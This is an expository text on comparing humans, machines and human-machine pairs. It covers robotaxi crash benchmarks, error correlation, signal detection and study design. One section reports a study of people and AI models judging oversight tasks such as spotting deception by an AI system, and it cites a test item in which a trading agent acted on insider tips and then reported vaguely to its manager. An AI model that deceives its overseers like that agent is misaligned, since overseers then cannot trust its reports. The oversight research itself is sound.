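Driving has the most developed human benchmarks, largely because of the robotaxi company Waymo. These benchmarks compare human drivers with cars that drive with nobody at the wheel, although the cars can request information from a remote worker in confusing situations. The crash rates therefore don't show how well a person and a machine drive together, but the method of counting human errors also applies to joint decision systems.

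Waymo's researchers take human crashes from police reports and human mileage from official traffic data for the counties where the robotaxis operate. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles. Because crash risk also varies within a county, they weight each area's human crash rate by how much Waymo drives there. The resulting human rate for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix but 6.71 in San Francisco. The researchers can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crashes are more frequent late at night, so if robotaxis do an unusually large share of their driving then, the benchmark understates the human crash rate for comparable driving.

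The unit of counting can also distort the comparison. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed cars over its own miles, so the human figure should count crashed vehicles too. In the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the lower figure would make a robotaxi fleet look almost 80% worse than it should.

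Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, while Waymo must report even minor ones to the federal road safety regulator. The regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and Waymo's researchers raise the human rate for injury crashes to account for this. They make no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so the human rates on those measures are probably too low.

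Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with these results:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The correction for unreported crashes affects the first row, but the gap remains without it. If the researchers made the correction by dividing the police count by 0.68, the uncorrected human rate is about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction is still 74%.

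The reduction varies by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the benchmark's prediction of 404, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a prediction of 169. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million miles, found no crash type in which Waymo did significantly worse than humans.

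The benchmark covers all drivers on the road because Waymo wants to know how its cars change the status quo. It therefore doesn't show how the cars compare with "careful and competent" drivers, which is the British question. Waymo does test how well its software avoids collisions against a model of a driver who is always sober and watching the road. But nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so the model doesn't provide a crash rate.

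### The Insurance Institute's count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, accounted for unreported crashes by removing the robotaxi crashes that a person wouldn't have reported and leaving the human police records unchanged (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines*, 2026).

The researchers started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed about crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Merging duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded those that happened off public roads, weren't crashes or occurred while a human was driving, along with two that had no usable description. Three reviewers then judged, for each of the remaining 736, whether a reasonable person would have called the police about the same impact in a car without expensive sensors or a company's name on its side. An incident counted if at least two reviewers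 answered "yes" or "maybe".

Of the crashes that passed this test, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas and years (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their rates.

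The result depends heavily on the filtering. Driverless Waymo cars accounted for 372 of the 736 incidents, and counting all 372 would have given a rate of 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate. Still, Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, so the conclusion would reverse only if more than about 139 of the 308 incidents the researchers excluded should have been counted.

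In both comparisons, Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but the size of the difference varies, especially in San Francisco. Waymo's figures show 90% fewer injury crashes there, while those of Teoh and colleagues show 76% fewer, and only 35% fewer crashes of all severities. Much of the disagreement comes from the human benchmark. Waymo puts the human injury rate at 6.71 per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would account for a factor of about 1.5. Geography probably explains much of the rest, because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most. The two comparisons also cover different periods. A single figure for San Francisco would depend on which human drivers the robotaxis are assumed to replace.

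Injury counts also favour a car that may be empty, because there are fewer people to hurt in a crash. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed, and 81% of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was aboard. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is inside, have fallen by a similar amount. That answers most of the objection for crashes in general.

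### Why deaths need more miles

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars in the 50 million miles they studied. In the same places, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one per 45 million. At that rate, human drivers would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles.

Counts of rare, independent events roughly follow a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is *m*, the probability of seeing none is e^(−*m*). With *m* = 1.1, this is 0.33, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same clean record.

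The upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is the fatal crash rate at which the cars would have had only a 5% chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash. If *m* is the expected number of fatal crashes over that distance, solving e^(−*m*) = 0.05 gives *m* = 3.0. Three fatal crashes in 50 million miles is one per 17 million, or 2.7 times the human rate of one per 45 million. The interval therefore runs from zero to 2.7 times the human rate, so the cars could be much safer than people or much more dangerous. They would have to drive about 3 × 45 = 135 million miles without a fatal crash to bring the upper limit down to the human rate.

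Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this kind of calculation for the RAND Corporation in *Driving to Safety*, before robotaxis had driven enough to test it. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they arrived at 275 million miles without a death, which is three divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is higher than 135 million because they used a national death rate, whereas the IIHS figures count vehicles involved in fatal crashes on city streets.

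Estimating a death rate precisely takes far more driving than showing that it is below some limit. GlobalSpec reports RAND's figure of 8.8 billion miles for estimating the rate to within 20% of the human rate. At the human rate, about 96 people would die over that distance. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, here about 9.8, so 1.96 standard deviations is about 20% of 96.

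Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately because, it says, it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the IIHS rate for human drivers, six fatal crashes would be expected over 271.3 million miles. Waymo could have no more than one for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Crashes causing serious injury or death are, taken together, common enough to show a significant difference. Waymo's percentages imply about three such crashes, where 58 would be expected at the benchmark rate. The 95% interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between 85% and 99% if the benchmark is right.

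### Human baselines in AI evaluation

AI developers often compare models with people on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Many of these comparisons omit details that could change the result. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports that introduced benchmarks for answering questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one report stated a time limit for the humans, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that studies omitting these details may have been careful, but readers can't tell.

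To measure how much viewing time and question order affect human accuracy, one study gave 960 questions from ten benchmarks to 120 people under four conditions. Participants saw an image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before the image or only afterwards. Among the 100 who took part online, accuracy rose from 67% with the brief view and the question afterwards to 81% with the question first and unlimited time. Thirteen of 20 AI models beat people in the first of these conditions, and six beat people in the second.

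The answer format had an even larger effect. Most of the experiment offered two possible answers. When another 33 people answered some of the questions with the benchmarks' original two to five options, accuracy fell by 16 to 21 percentage points, though guesses are also less likely to be right when there are more options. On V\*, a benchmark about finding small details in large images, the published human score is 99%. Participants in the new study scored at most 61%, but they answered only a sample of the questions and couldn't zoom in, so neither score represents human performance on V\* under all conditions.

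Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first and giving them unlimited time to look, since this is closest to how models are tested. If the answer depends on fine detail, people should be able to zoom in, or researchers should report that the display limited what people could see.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, has a similar list for human baselines. Developers should state how many people took part, what qualified them, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference. An evaluator of a hospital or court system could use the same list almost unchanged, adding how much results varied between people and how many cases each person judged.

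### When the reference standard is wrong

Even a well-matched benchmark will give misleading results if the answer key contains errors. Human raters often write the key, so scoring against it penalizes a machine that is right where the raters were wrong and credits a human who makes the same mistake they did.

Suppose a human and a machine each answer a yes-or-no question about 1,000 scans, and the raters' answers are wrong for 60 of them. The machine actually makes 40 errors, including ten on those 60 scans. The human makes 70 errors, including 45 on those scans, because people tend to find the same images confusing.

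| | Actual errors | Right but scored as wrong | Wrong but scored as right | Errors as scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 40 | 50 | 10 | 80 |
| Human | 70 | 15 | 45 | 40 |

The machine makes far fewer errors than the human but appears to make twice as many. Even a perfect machine would be counted as making 60 errors, so it would still appear worse than the human.

In the image study, each of the 20 models correctly answered between 32 and 71 of the 960 questions that most people got wrong even when they saw the question first and had unlimited time. Using the majority answer as the key would have counted all of these correct answers as errors. Many of these questions probably involved details too small for people to see on the screen.

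Experts should re-examine every case where the machine disagrees with the key and a random sample of the cases where it agrees, without knowing which answer came from the machine. If they reviewed only the disagreements in the example, they would remove the 50 errors wrongly counted against the machine but would find only 30 of the 40 it made, because they would miss the ten scans that the machine and the raters both got wrong. Where something better than opinion exists, such as a biopsy, it should replace the raters' answers, though selective labels make this impossible for some cases.

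Some questions have no factual answer that raters could get wrong. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) had 117 people answer questions from nine benchmarks about subjects such as irony, moral permissibility and other people's beliefs. On average, people agreed with a question's single official answer only 69.7% of the time. When they judged whether a remark was supportive, agreement was 45%, lower than guessing would produce. The official answer for "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was "unsupportive", but participants rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average.

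Ying and colleagues argue that on subjective questions like these, the reference should be the whole distribution of human answers. Suppose 60% of people think a joke is acceptable and 40% don't. If the majority view is the answer key, a model that estimates a 99% chance that someone finds the joke acceptable gets the same mark as one that estimates 60%, although only the second estimate is correct. The distribution can also inform decisions. If a moderator deletes the joke, 60% of people will think that a mistake, and if the moderator leaves it up, 40% will. Deletion therefore has the lower expected loss only if wrongly leaving a joke up is more than 1.5 times as bad as wrongly deleting one.

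Answers may vary because a question is badly worded, even when people agree about the joke. An average can also hide a split between two groups, each confident in its answer. Ying and colleagues mention the photograph of a dress that some people saw as one pair of colours and others as another, with hardly anyone unsure.

They don't recommend this approach for questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a mathematical proof works, because a machine would get credit for copying human mistakes. Whether a patient has a tumour, for example, doesn't depend on how radiologists vote. Their disagreement is still worth recording, because it shows which scans are hard and where the answer key is most likely to be wrong.

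## Calculating whether human and machine errors cancel or compound

Even a fair comparison of error rates doesn't show how well a human and a machine will do as a pair. If a radiologist misses 20% of cancers and the software misses 30%, a clinic that acts on a flag from either could miss anywhere from 0% to 20% of cancers. To measure how often both miss the same cancer, an evaluator needs a reference standard and cases that the two have judged separately.

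### The table of joint outcomes

Let *h* be the human's error rate, *m* the machine's, and *b* the share of cases on which both err. Every case then falls into one of four cells:

| | Machine right | Machine errs |
|---|---|---|
| Human right | 1 − h − m + b | m − b |
| Human errs | h − b | b |

If human and machine errors were independent, the rate at which both err on the same case, *b*, would equal the product of their individual error rates, *hm*. The excess joint error, *b* − *hm*, is positive when the two tend to fail on the same cases and negative when they tend to fail on different ones.

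To compare pairs with different error rates, statisticians convert the excess into a correlation, φ. Score each party 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The human's score has mean *h* and variance *h*(1 − *h*), and the machine's has mean *m* and variance *m*(1 − *m*). The product of the two scores is 1 only when both err, so its mean is *b*, and the covariance of the scores is *b* − *hm*. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives φ, and rearranging gives a formula that also appears in Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*:

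b = hm + φ√(h(1 − h) × m(1 − m))

Independent errors have a φ of 0. A φ of 1 is possible only when both parties have the same error rate. For the radiologist and the software above, φ can range from −0.33, when they never miss the same cancer, to 0.76, when the software misses every cancer the radiologist misses. A φ of 0.4 is more than half the maximum for this pair, and an evaluator should report *b* alongside φ.

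The table also gives an upper limit on what the pair can gain. A perfect selector, who picks the right answer whenever either party gives it, errs only when both do. This lowers the error rate to *b*, a gain over the better party of *h* − *b* if the human is more accurate and *m* − *b* if the machine is. Either way, the gain is the smaller of the two cells in which only one party is right. No rule that chooses between two finished answers can do better, although a discussion might produce an answer that neither party started with.

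When the machine is much more accurate than the human, the few cases that only the human gets right limit how much the human can add to joint accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found this pattern on most of its datasets. In one set of fact-finding questions, people were right and the AI wrong on only 12 items, all simple questions that a single search could answer.

### How the combining rule changes the result

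The running example has 100 people with cancer and 900 healthy people. The human misses 20% of the cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy people, while the machine misses 30% and wrongly flags 5%. Suppose a clinic refers a scan when either one flags it. If their errors are independent, both miss 100 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 cancers. Both clear a healthy scan 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the time, so the other 14.5% of healthy people, or about 131, get a false alarm. If a miss counts as ten false alarms, the loss is about 191, below the 290 for the human alone and the 345 for the machine alone.

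If both must flag a scan, the clinic catches 56% of cancers (0.8 × 0.7) and misses 44. False alarms fall to about 5, but the loss is about 445, which is higher than the loss for either party alone.

Now suppose φ is 0.4 among both the diseased and the healthy. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured a similar value, 0.41, between people and an AI model in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, though on very different tasks. The number of cancers that both parties miss rises from 6 to about 13. The number of healthy people whom both falsely flag rises from about 5 to 28, so the number with at least one false alarm falls to 90 + 45 − 28 = 107.

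| Overlap of errors | Misses and false alarms if either can refer | Loss | Misses and false alarms if both must flag | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 135 | 135 | 50 and 0 | 500 |
| Independent errors | 6 and 131 | 191 | 44 and 5 | 445 |
| φ = 0.4 | 13 and 107 | 240 | 37 and 28 | 395 |
| Greatest possible | 20 and 90 | 290 | 30 and 45 | 345 |

When either the human or the machine can refer a case, more overlap between their errors increases misses and reduces false alarms. When both must agree to refer it, more overlap has the opposite effect. At the greatest possible overlap, letting either refer gives the same results as the human alone, and requiring both gives the same results as the machine alone.

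A clinic that assumed independence would expect its loss to fall by about 99 points when it let either party refer. With a φ of 0.4, the loss would fall by only 50. Letting either party refer still achieves complementarity as long as a miss counts as much as more than about 3.7 false alarms. Requiring both flags achieves it when a miss counts as much as fewer than about 2.5. Between those weights, the clinic would do best to use the machine alone.

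Estimating the overlap requires many diseased cases. If the human and the machine both miss the same 13 of 100 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate runs from about 8% to 21%. That interval covers most of the range between independent errors and complete overlap.

Radpour's case for judging laboratory safety models as part of a larger system includes a table that multiplies the human's miss rate by the AI's, which assumes independence. Here are the same three scenarios with a φ of 0.4:

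| Hazards the human finds | Hazards the AI finds | Missed by both if independent | Missed by both if φ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 8% | 16% |
| 80% | 70% | 6% | 13% |
| 50% (night shift) | 70% | 15% | 24% |

The AI still helps in every row, and helps a tired researcher most. But in the middle row it removes a third of the missed hazards, not the 70% that the original table implied. The original table also assumes that people act on every correct warning. If they acted on only 34%, as in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, the pair in the middle row would still miss about 18% of hazards.

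### Where the overlap comes from

Human and machine errors can overlap simply because some cases are hard for both. Suppose half the scans are easy and half are hard, and each party errs on 5% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. Even if their errors are independent within each half, they err together on about 10% of all scans, compared with the 6% expected if errors at their overall rate of 25% were independent, which gives a φ of 0.21. The shared errors are real, but the overlap will change if the mix of cases does, so it helps to calculate φ separately for each type of case.

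Mistakes in the answer key can make human and machine errors appear to overlap more than they do, because the evaluator marks both wrong when both gave the right answer. Suppose the human and the machine are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, their errors are independent, and the key is wrong on 5% of questions. The evaluator would then score both as wrong on 5% of questions, although both were wrong on 1%, and would calculate a φ of about 0.25 instead of 0. Checking the cases where both disagree with the key would reveal its mistakes.

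The human and the machine may also rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* measures a machine's value to a particular person by how much it could improve that person's decisions, which may be far more or less than the machine's value when used alone. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and doctors treat only those with at least a 50% chance of having it. A positive finding by the doctor multiplies the odds of disease by 20, which raises the probability to 17%. A positive finding by the machine, from separate evidence, does the same. Neither finding alone would lead to treatment, but together they raise the probability to 80%. If the machine's finding came from the same evidence as the doctor's, it would add nothing.

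The machine's report could do harm, because the doctor might count the same evidence twice. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease and a positive blood test multiplies the odds by four, which raises the probability to 31%. The machine then reports a positive result based on the same test. A doctor who treats this report as new evidence multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 64%.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* calls this mistake correlation neglect and models its effects mathematically. If little of the evidence overlaps, people do better with the machine's advice even when they ignore the overlap. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak machine makes their decisions worse, and only a strong machine helps. If nearly all the evidence overlaps, letting one party decide alone is always better.

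Whether people make the mistake seems to depend on the task. In *Normative evidence weighing and accumulation in correlated environments*, participants watched pairs of stars on a screen and judged whether the source was on the left or the right. They mostly adjusted for the correlation between the stars' positions, but slightly misjudged its size. However, they could watch the two stars move together, whereas a doctor usually can't see how much of a machine's answer comes from a test the doctor has already read.

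### Combining evidence as well as answers

A yes-or-no answer leaves out how strong the evidence was. Suppose two observers are each right 80% of the time, whether or not the disease is present. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so someone who has only their answers can do no better than toss a coin. The pair will be right 80% of the time, however much their errors overlap. If false alarms and misses are equally common and equally serious, the pair can do better than either observer alone only if someone knows which observer has the stronger evidence.

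Signal detection theory describes how much that knowledge could help. It treats each observer's impression of a case as a number that includes random noise. Diseased cases produce higher numbers on average, and the observer flags any case above a cutoff. Sensitivity, *d*, is the gap between the averages for diseased and healthy cases, measured in standard deviations of the noise. This is different from a medical test's sensitivity. An observer who is right 80% of the time, with the cutoff halfway between the averages, has a *d* of 1.68.

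Now average the two observers' numbers. The gap between diseased and healthy cases remains *d*, but some of the noise cancels. If the two noises have a correlation of *r*, the variance of their average is (1 + *r*)/2. Dividing the gap by the new standard deviation gives the pair's sensitivity:

joint sensitivity = d√(2/(1 + r))

Two observers who are each right 80% of the time can reach about 88% together if their noise is independent. They reach about 83% if their noise has a correlation of *r* = 0.5, and they gain nothing if *r* = 1. These figures are upper limits because averaging is the best rule for two equally good observers in this model.

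Sorkin and Dai (1993), in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, applied signal detection theory to groups by adapting models of how a listener combines sounds from several partly correlated channels. Sorkin and Dai (1994), in *Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group*, defined the ideal group as the one that makes the best use of its members' evidence. If each of *n* observers has sensitivity *d*, and the noise of any two has correlation *r*, the ideal group's sensitivity is *d*√(*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)). When *r* is 0.5, no group, however large, can do better than two such observers with independent noise.

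The noise correlation *r* is usually higher than the error correlation φ, because scoring answers only as right or wrong discards some information about how they are related. For two observers at 80% accuracy, an *r* of 0.5 corresponds to a φ of about 0.29. A φ of 0.4 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.64, which limits the pair's combined accuracy to about 82%.

Guo and colleagues offer their own formula for a pair's best possible accuracy and a threshold of error correlation above which they say pairing can't improve accuracy. Evaluators should avoid both. For two independent observers who are each 80% accurate, the formula gives about 98%, ten points more than they could achieve by combining their evidence ideally.

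Signal detection theory also helps separate the second party's contribution from the effect of a lower cutoff. If the theory's assumptions hold, the human and the machine in the running example have almost equal sensitivity (2.12 and 2.17), and the machine misses more because its cutoff is stricter. Lowering that cutoff to suit a ten-to-one weighting would give the machine about 13 misses and 135 false alarms, a loss of about 264. With a φ of 0.4, letting either party refer reduces the loss from 290 to 240, so lowering the machine's cutoff would achieve about half of that gain without the human. An evaluator should therefore compare the pair with each party working alone at its best cutoff.

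A person who sees only the machine's yes or no can still use it well by changing their own cutoff. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) gives an example in which a person with an independent aid should use a cutoff of −1.32 after an alert and 0.31 otherwise. The person should need much less evidence to agree with an alert than to flag a case the aid has cleared. If the person and the aid share some noise, the cutoff should usually move less.

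### People and AI on 3,957 oversight tasks

Shi and colleagues made one of the largest measurements of this kind of overlap. In July and August 2026, 416 people recruited online gave 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included spotting deception by an AI system, deciding whether a household robot should carry out a request, and checking facts. Three people judged each item in each condition, and the researchers counted their most common answer as the human answer. Groups of three working without help were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.3% of the time.

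| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Human wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

A perfect selector, which is right whenever the human or the AI is right, would be correct 78.0% of the time, 12.7 points better than the AI alone. It would have reached 87% if human and AI errors had been independent, because both would then have been wrong on 13% of items instead of 22%.

Differences in difficulty between the datasets explain only a little of the overlap between human and machine errors. On the 3,163 items kept for testing, the excess joint error is 9.2 points overall and averages about 7.5 points when calculated within each dataset. Faulty labels may explain some of the rest, since the researchers accepted datasets with up to 10% of labels wrong. They also excluded tasks on which a screening model scored 70% or more, so these error rates don't describe AI performance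 in general.

The committees complemented Sonnet better than a second AI did. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was slightly more accurate than the committees on the test items, but its errors correlated more strongly with Sonnet's (0.60, compared with 0.41 for the committees). A perfect selector would reach 79.1% accuracy with Sonnet and the committees, but only 74.9% with Sonnet and Gemini. The committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

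People and Sonnet also made different kinds of errors. On one group of household tasks, people refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. Among the safe requests, Sonnet accepted 15 that people refused, and people accepted only one that Sonnet refused. A robot that refused whenever people or Sonnet objected would therefore refuse 48 more unsafe requests than it would with Sonnet alone, but also 15 more safe ones.

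#### What happened when people had AI help

Shi and colleagues tried two forms of assistance. In one, Sonnet showed people up to three possible answers in random order, with a short argument for each. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and answered those where its confidence was high, and people answered the rest. Overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% without assistance, 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's.

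These averages hide a large change in which items people got right. On items that Sonnet got wrong, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with Sonnet's suggestions. On items that Sonnet got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points. With Gemini's help, accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell similarly, from 36.2% to 21.8%.

With Sonnet's suggestions, φ between the committees and Sonnet rises from 0.39 to about 0.62 across all the items, which is roughly the same as the correlation between the two AI models. The perfect selector's accuracy falls from 78% to about 72%. An evaluator who looked only at average human accuracy would see a drop of less than one point.

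The comparison doesn't prove that the assistance caused these changes. The researchers collected each condition in a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Each form of assistance also used only one model, which makes it impossible to separate the method's effect from the model's. And the researchers compared people's answers with those each model gave on its own, which sometimes differed from what it showed people. On two of the datasets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping people. Still, people's accuracy where the AI was wrong fell sharply with both forms of assistance, as one would expect if they were adopting the AI's mistakes.

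Some of the early data were misleading because the groups being compared differed in size. On one dataset, about seven people had answered each question without help, compared with about three in the assisted groups. A larger committee usually votes more accurately, so assistance appeared to make people less accurate. The researchers removed the older answers that had caused the imbalance. An evaluator who plans to use one radiologist should measure how much one radiologist's errors overlap with the machine's, because a committee makes fewer errors and may make different ones.

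#### Why choosing between the answers gained little

A router is a program that decides whose answer to use for each item. Compared with using the AI alone, choosing the human's answer gains a correct item when only the human was right and loses one when only the AI was right. Shi and colleagues tested routers in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they chose the best router for each combination after seeing the results, those routers scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the two parties. In the pooled test results, routing between Sonnet and unassisted people gained about 0.9 points over Sonnet alone, while a perfect router would have gained 12.

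The routers mostly lacked a reliable sign of who was wrong. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right answer had the higher stated confidence 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 68% for Gemini's confidence and 64% for agreement within the human committees. One router always chose Gemini. Another sent 83 more items to people than a simpler version did, and these extra referrals corrected 17 of Sonnet's errors but introduced 16 new ones.

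The AI also gave some wrong answers consistently. On unsafe household tasks, one router missed 39 chances for people to correct Sonnet because Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times and the router settled ties in the AI's favour. Three routers missed the same 59% of the available human corrections on three safety and deception datasets.

Signal detection theory suggests that the perfect selector was not a realistic target. For two observers with unequal sensitivities d₁ and d₂, the best joint sensitivity is √((d₁² + d₂² − 2r d₁d₂)/(1 − r²)). If the committees and Sonnet were two such observers answering yes-or-no questions, with the accuracies and overlap in the table, the ideal combination would be right about 66% of the time, less than a percentage point better than Sonnet alone. This estimate is rough because it treats every item as equally difficult. Better routers might use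 differences between items, but they would need information that the two parties' confidence doesn't provide.

In a dataset of cultural questions, each with four statements to mark as true or false, the number of statements Sonnet marked true was a possible clue to whether it or people would win a disagreement. When Sonnet marked more than one statement as true, people won 96 of the disagreements and Sonnet won 23. When it marked exactly one, Sonnet won 133 and people won 20. A router that used this pattern would have scored about six points higher than Sonnet. However, the researchers found the pattern by looking at the answers, and it depends on most of the questions having exactly one true statement. It would need testing on new questions, and a simple instruction to Sonnet might work just as well.

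Routing and assistance can also interfere with each other. In one item, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and told its manager that it had considered the tips. The answer key labels this report not deceptive. All three people who worked alone agreed, while all three who saw Sonnet's suggestions called it deceptive. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a router to pass the item to people, but that would have helped only if those people hadn't seen the suggestions.

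### Errors in forecasts

When the answers are numbers, averaging them can cancel errors. If one forecaster is ten points too high and another is ten points too low, their average is exactly right. If two forecasters have the same mean squared error and each one's errors average to zero, averaging their forecasts multiplies the mean squared error by (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Averaging therefore halves the mean squared error when the errors are independent, but reduces it by only 5% when their correlation is 0.9.

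*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) covers when a person who doesn't know how good a machine is can be sure of benefiting from its forecasts. In the model, the person knows how their own forecasts relate to the truth and to the machine's forecasts, but knows only that the machine is informative to at least some minimum degree. If the person's and the machine's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, giving the machine a small weight is guaranteed to reduce the squared error.

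With positively correlated errors, the guarantee holds only if

γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's forecasts that is noise)

where γ is the largest possible covariance between the errors and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the machine's forecasts and the truth. If noise makes up 60% of the variance in the person's forecasts, γ must be less than 0.6δ, but if noise makes up only 20%, it must be less than 0.2δ. A good forecaster can therefore tolerate less overlap than a poor one. Someone who has measured the machine's accuracy on past cases doesn't need this guarantee, because they can give the right weight to any new information it adds.

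Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between human and machine errors in two sets of forecasts. On 181 questions from ForecastBench, which tests how well people and AI predict real events, the correlation between human experts and the language model GPT-5 was 0.963. For predictions of the size of an effect in 43 social science experiments, the correlation between people and the smaller GPT-5-mini was 0.216.

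The ForecastBench figure is weaker evidence of shared blind spots than it looks. When an event is unpredictable, its outcome moves both forecasters' errors in the same direction. If two people forecast fair coin tosses by independently choosing 40% or 60% at random, their errors would have a correlation of 0.96, although they share no mistaken beliefs about the coin. An evaluator can avoid this effect by calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't, as the running example does for diseased and healthy people.

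The human forecasts on ForecastBench also had a mean squared error of 0.514. Answering 50% every time would have given an error of at most 0.25, so the data or the scoring may be unusual. The lower correlation on the social science experiments is less affected by the coin-toss problem, because an effect size can take many values.

Even there, the model's forecasts improved accuracy only slightly. Byun and Wilder first rescaled the human forecasts to fit the results as well as possible, which gave a mean squared error of 0.00524. Adding the model's forecasts reduced it by less than 3%, to 0.00510. They also tried prompts that told the model to predict and correct human errors, reason differently from people or take a contrarian view. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task produced a negative correlation. With the contrarian prompt on the social science experiments, the correlation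 was −0.338 and the combined error fell to 0.00490. The model's own forecasts became less accurate with that prompt, so someone testing the model alone would have rejected the version that improved the human forecasts most.

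## Designing a study that compares human, machine and the two together

Records of how a human and a machine each judged the same cases show how well the two could perform together. Measuring their actual joint performance requires comparing the decisions people make with the machine's output to those they make without it.

The evaluator must first define a good decision. *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, lists four requirements: the unknown fact on which the decision depends, the information people get about it, the actions open to them, and a rule for scoring each action once the fact is known. The evaluator can use these to work out the best decision the information allows. Without that benchmark, the evaluator has no grounds for calling people's decisions flawed. For example, a radiologist who clears a mammogram on which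 a tumour doesn't show hasn't misread the scan, even though the screening programme has missed a cancer.

### Which arms to run

An arm is a group of cases that a study handles in one way. Two arms, human alone and human with machine, are enough to test for augmentation. Testing for complementarity also requires a machine-only arm, because the machine might do better alone than with the human. Most of the comparisons in *AutoAnalysis* did not measure the machine's performance alone.

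A machine-alone arm takes almost no extra work if the evaluator has the correct answer to every case, since the software can run on stored cases. Laboratory studies meet this condition by using old cases with known answers, but they usually include a far higher proportion of diseased cases than a clinic sees. Readers who expect half the scans to show cancer tend to flag more of them, so their error rates may differ from those in the clinic.

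A study meant to inform a purchase also needs an arm for the process that the machine would replace. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that compared AI-supported screening with the existing practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram. That comparison suits a European screening programme but is less useful in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each scan.

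### Whether people answer before they see the advice

In a sequential design, a person records an answer, sees the machine's, and may then revise their own. Because both of the person's answers are to the same case, differences in difficulty between cases don't affect the comparison. The evaluator can also see every changed answer and whether the change was an improvement. Campagner and colleagues reanalysed studies of this kind.

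When people record an answer before seeing the machine's advice, they may defend that answer, so the study may understate how often they would follow advice shown from the start. The design also gives people a second look at each case, which might improve their answers even without advice. A comparison group that looks twice without advice would show how much of the gain comes from the second look.

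The MASAI trial hid part of the software's output until radiologists had finished reading the mammogram. They could see its risk score from the start, but not its marks on suspicious spots. Hernström and colleagues report only the final decisions, so we can't tell from their results how often the marks changed a radiologist's mind.

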